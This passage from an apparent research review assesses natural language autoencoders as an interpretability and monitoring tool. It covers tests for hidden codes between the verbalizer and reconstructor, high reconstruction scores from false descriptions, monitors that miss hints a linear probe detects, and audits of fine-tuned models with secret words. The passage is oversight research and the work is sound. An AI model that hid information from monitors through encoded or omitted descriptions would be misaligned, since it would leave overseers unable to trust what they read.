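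Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true claim also worsened the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one, but this difference is too noisy for judging individual claims. The team reads the descriptions for recurring themes and tries to confirm what it finds with other methods.

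These patterns all come from claims that a person can check against the text. People mainly want an NLA for claims about the model's reasoning, which they can't check this way and which may not follow the same patterns.

The team also tested whether the verbalizer and reconstructor had developed a hidden code. They paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their order or translated them into French, then gave them to the reconstructor. These changes should have destroyed any information held in the exact choice or order of words, but the FVE fell only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. Summarising each description in two or three sentences caused a large drop, but a summary also removes ordinary information.

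These tests would miss a code based on false statements. If the verbalizer wrote "Portugal" every time an activation represented Spain, the reconstructor could learn to map "Portugal" to the activation for Spain, and translating the description into French would preserve the error. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* proves that if a consistent rule changes every description and the reconstructor reverses the rule before rebuilding the activation, every reconstruction score stays the same, even though a person reading the descriptions gets different information.

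Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, make the same objection in philosophical terms. They argue that a good reconstruction shows that a description is enough to identify an activation, not that the description is correct.

### Good reconstructions from false descriptions

An outside experiment on Qwen2.5-7B suggests that this is a practical problem as well as a logical one. As *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* recounts, researchers trained one NLA normally and another whose warm start used deliberately false descriptions. These were the results at the end of training:

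| Warm start | FVE | Claims judged plausible |
|---|---|---|
| Normal descriptions | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| False descriptions | 0.68 | 0.7% |

The two FVEs are almost equal, although one NLA made about ten times as many plausible claims. During reinforcement learning, the share of the normal NLA's claims that were plausible also fell from 21% after the warm start. A language model judged plausibility, so the exact rates depend on how strict it was. Still, a high FVE doesn't guarantee that even one claim in ten is true.

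Copying the input can also produce a high FVE. In an experiment with Qwen3-8B, Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor on the last 12 tokens of the original text instead of a description. It reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for an NLA that read activations from 12 neighbouring tokens. That NLA quoted an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text, while their standard NLA quoted 2.8. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also saw some quoting, but point out that their descriptions are too short to reproduce the whole input. The Qwen result suggests that an NLA wouldn't have to reproduce all of it, because a dozen tokens contain most of what the reconstructor needs.

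Chalnev's own test has a similar weakness. Descriptions from his system identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. He took this mostly as confirmation that the two models had learned to work together, "not that the descriptions are good". Linear probes classified the same activations better than his system did.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) evaluates each claim in a description separately and compares the score from the reconstructor trained with the verbalizer to the score from an independent reconstructor. A claim counts as faithful only if it is true of the activation and grounded in it.

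### Can a monitor use the descriptions?

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* directly tests whether the descriptions help to tell a true account of a conversation from a false one. It uses the public NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 12B on 96 and 93 real conversations, respectively. A language model writes a short true account of one aspect of each conversation, then writes up to eight false versions by changing one or two claims. For example, a user creating a "reality-shifting adventure" becomes one creating a "time-traveling adventure". A judge reads the NLA's description of one activation near the end of the conversation and picks the account that the description supports.

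Some false versions are easy to spot because the edits sound unnatural. The judge therefore repeats the task with a description from a different conversation, and the score from this run serves as a floor. The gain is the share of the distance between the floor and a perfect score that the right description covers:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{floor}}{1 - \text{floor}}$$

These are the results for Qwen:

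| What the judge reads | Score for finding the right conversation | Score for finding the true account | Floor | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation | 0.970 | 0.999 | 0.603 | 99.7% |
| The NLA's description | 0.857 | 0.615 | 0.563 | 12.0% |

The judge could usually match the description to its conversation, a task on which guessing would score 0.5. But the description did little to help the judge reject false claims about that conversation. The gain was higher for Gemma, at about 26%. Gemma's gain was 19% when the judge was given an activation oracle's answer to a generic request instead of the NLA's description.

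Some of the details may not have been in the activation. A linear probe trained to predict the general content of the conversation from the same vector had a gain of only 17%. Anyone who has the conversation would also just read it, so a second test is more important for oversight because its answer isn't in the text.

In this test, the prompt includes a hint about the answer to a multiple-choice question, such as a professor's opinion. The hint sometimes changes the model's answer and sometimes points to the answer the model would have given anyway. The prompts look alike in both cases, and only a separate run without the hint shows which case it is. A linear probe on Qwen's activation distinguished the two cases with an AUROC of 0.73 on one set of questions and 0.72 on another. For Gemma, the figures were 0.87 and 0.76.

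None of the NLAs' descriptions (465 for Qwen and 630 for Gemma) mentioned a hint, and no monitor that read them had a gain above 8%. The activations contained this information in a form that a simple classifier could extract, but the verbalizers left almost all of it out. The test covers one token position and two fairly small models, and descriptions of other tokens might mention the hint.

Bazzani and Mossing had some success with a similar test. They marked a wrong answer with a symbol that had marked the correct answer in 30 earlier questions. Their NLA read the activation at the symbol itself, and the judge also got 48 labelled descriptions from other cases as examples. The NLA's score rose early in training and then stopped improving. None of their changes to the method raised it further.

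### Information that the target model can't report

The best outside evidence for NLAs comes from facts that a model seems to encode without being able to state. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B texts and asked for the author's age group, the author's native language or the period in which a book was written, wording each question in 32 ways. For almost every wording, Qwen was more accurate when it read the NLA's descriptions of a few activations than when it read the text itself.

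A text reader is therefore not always the better choice, at least if the reader is Qwen. The far more capable Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the text alone, so the descriptions didn't reveal anything a strong reader couldn't infer. They exposed information the small model had but didn't use in its answers. This could be valuable for the most capable models, since no stronger model would be available to read their text.

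All the scores rose in the first 100 of 500 training steps. After that, the reconstructions kept improving, but descriptions of mathematical problems became less likely to mention a plausible way to solve them, and accuracy on historical periods fell. Bazzani and Mossing suspect that the verbalizer gradually drops information that would help an auditor but contributes little to the reconstruction.

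The researchers also tried to improve the method. Their best version reads 28 layers instead of one, along with a weighted average of earlier activations. Its training ends with 50 steps in which Claude rewards true claims and penalises false ones. This made the descriptions substantially more accurate and improved most of the other scores. When the researchers used the same reward from the start of training, the verbalizer made fewer false claims, mainly because its descriptions became vague.

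NLAs also take a lot of compute, because they write about 500 tokens for every activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a text longer than about 10,000 tokens. Bazzani and Mossing therefore tried describing the average activation over a run of tokens. This worked well when the model had made up a result, because signs of fabrication were present throughout the passage, but badly for a secret word that showed up mostly at a single token.

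### Describing what fine-tuning changed

An NLA is trained on one model's activations, and training a new one for every fine-tuned copy of that model would be expensive. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) tests whether existing NLAs can read the activations of fine-tuned copies and describe how the copies differ from the original.

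The first experiment tested whether a verbalizer can handle sums and differences of activations, using the analogy in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" should give "queen". Across four models and 30,176 such combinations, the description contained the expected word 80% to 87% of the time and almost never contained the subtracted word. Simple association with the third word can't explain this result, because the expected word still appeared 77% to 82% of the time in combinations where a description of the third word alone never mentioned it.

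The existing NLAs worked about as well on lightly fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-7B and the two Gemma models as on the originals. Reconstruction was noticeably worse for fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.3 70B, and it failed for a version of Qwen trained on more than 5 trillion additional tokens, mostly code.

Blasi Núñez and colleagues then used models with secret words, like those in the tests of activation oracles. They subtracted the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's and had the verbalizer describe the difference. This revealed the secret word for most of the models. The most informative tokens came before the user's message, where the activations are the same for every question, so an auditor wouldn't need to think of a clever prompt. But "book" came up for nearly every model, so finding it for the model whose secret word was "book" is only weak evidence that the method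 worked there.

NLAs can sometimes reveal the secret word without subtraction. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* applied NLAs to the ordinary activations of twelve such models, and the descriptions contained the secret word at 14% to 27% of token positions.

NLAs did less well when the change was a general tendency. As in the misalignment audit with activation oracles, an agent had to work out what fine-tuning had changed in models that give harmful advice. These are its average grades, from 1 to 5, on three such models:

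| What the agent used | Grade |
|---|---|
| Activation Difference Lens | 3.55 |
| Activation oracle | 3.18 |
| NLA | 2.67 |
| Only questions to the two models | 1.80 |

The Activation Difference Lens, which needs no training, combines Patchscopes, the logit lens and steering. The NLA's descriptions usually began with the type of text, such as a blog article, and mentioned financial advice only in passing, if at all. The agent tended to treat the repeated remarks about format as the main finding. The warm start may partly explain the descriptions' emphasis on format, since it teaches the verbalizer to describe texts this way.

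Blasi Núñez and colleagues also trained two NLAs further on differences between activations, with a bonus for naming the right word. On seven secret words that were not in the training data, the Qwen NLA's descriptions named the right one 35.8% of the time, up from 9.2%. They rarely named another model's secret word, so the NLA had not just learned to guess more often. The Gemma NLA's rate rose only from 5.9% to 10.0%. The bonus requires training examples with known secrets, although NLAs were supposed to remove the need for correct answers.
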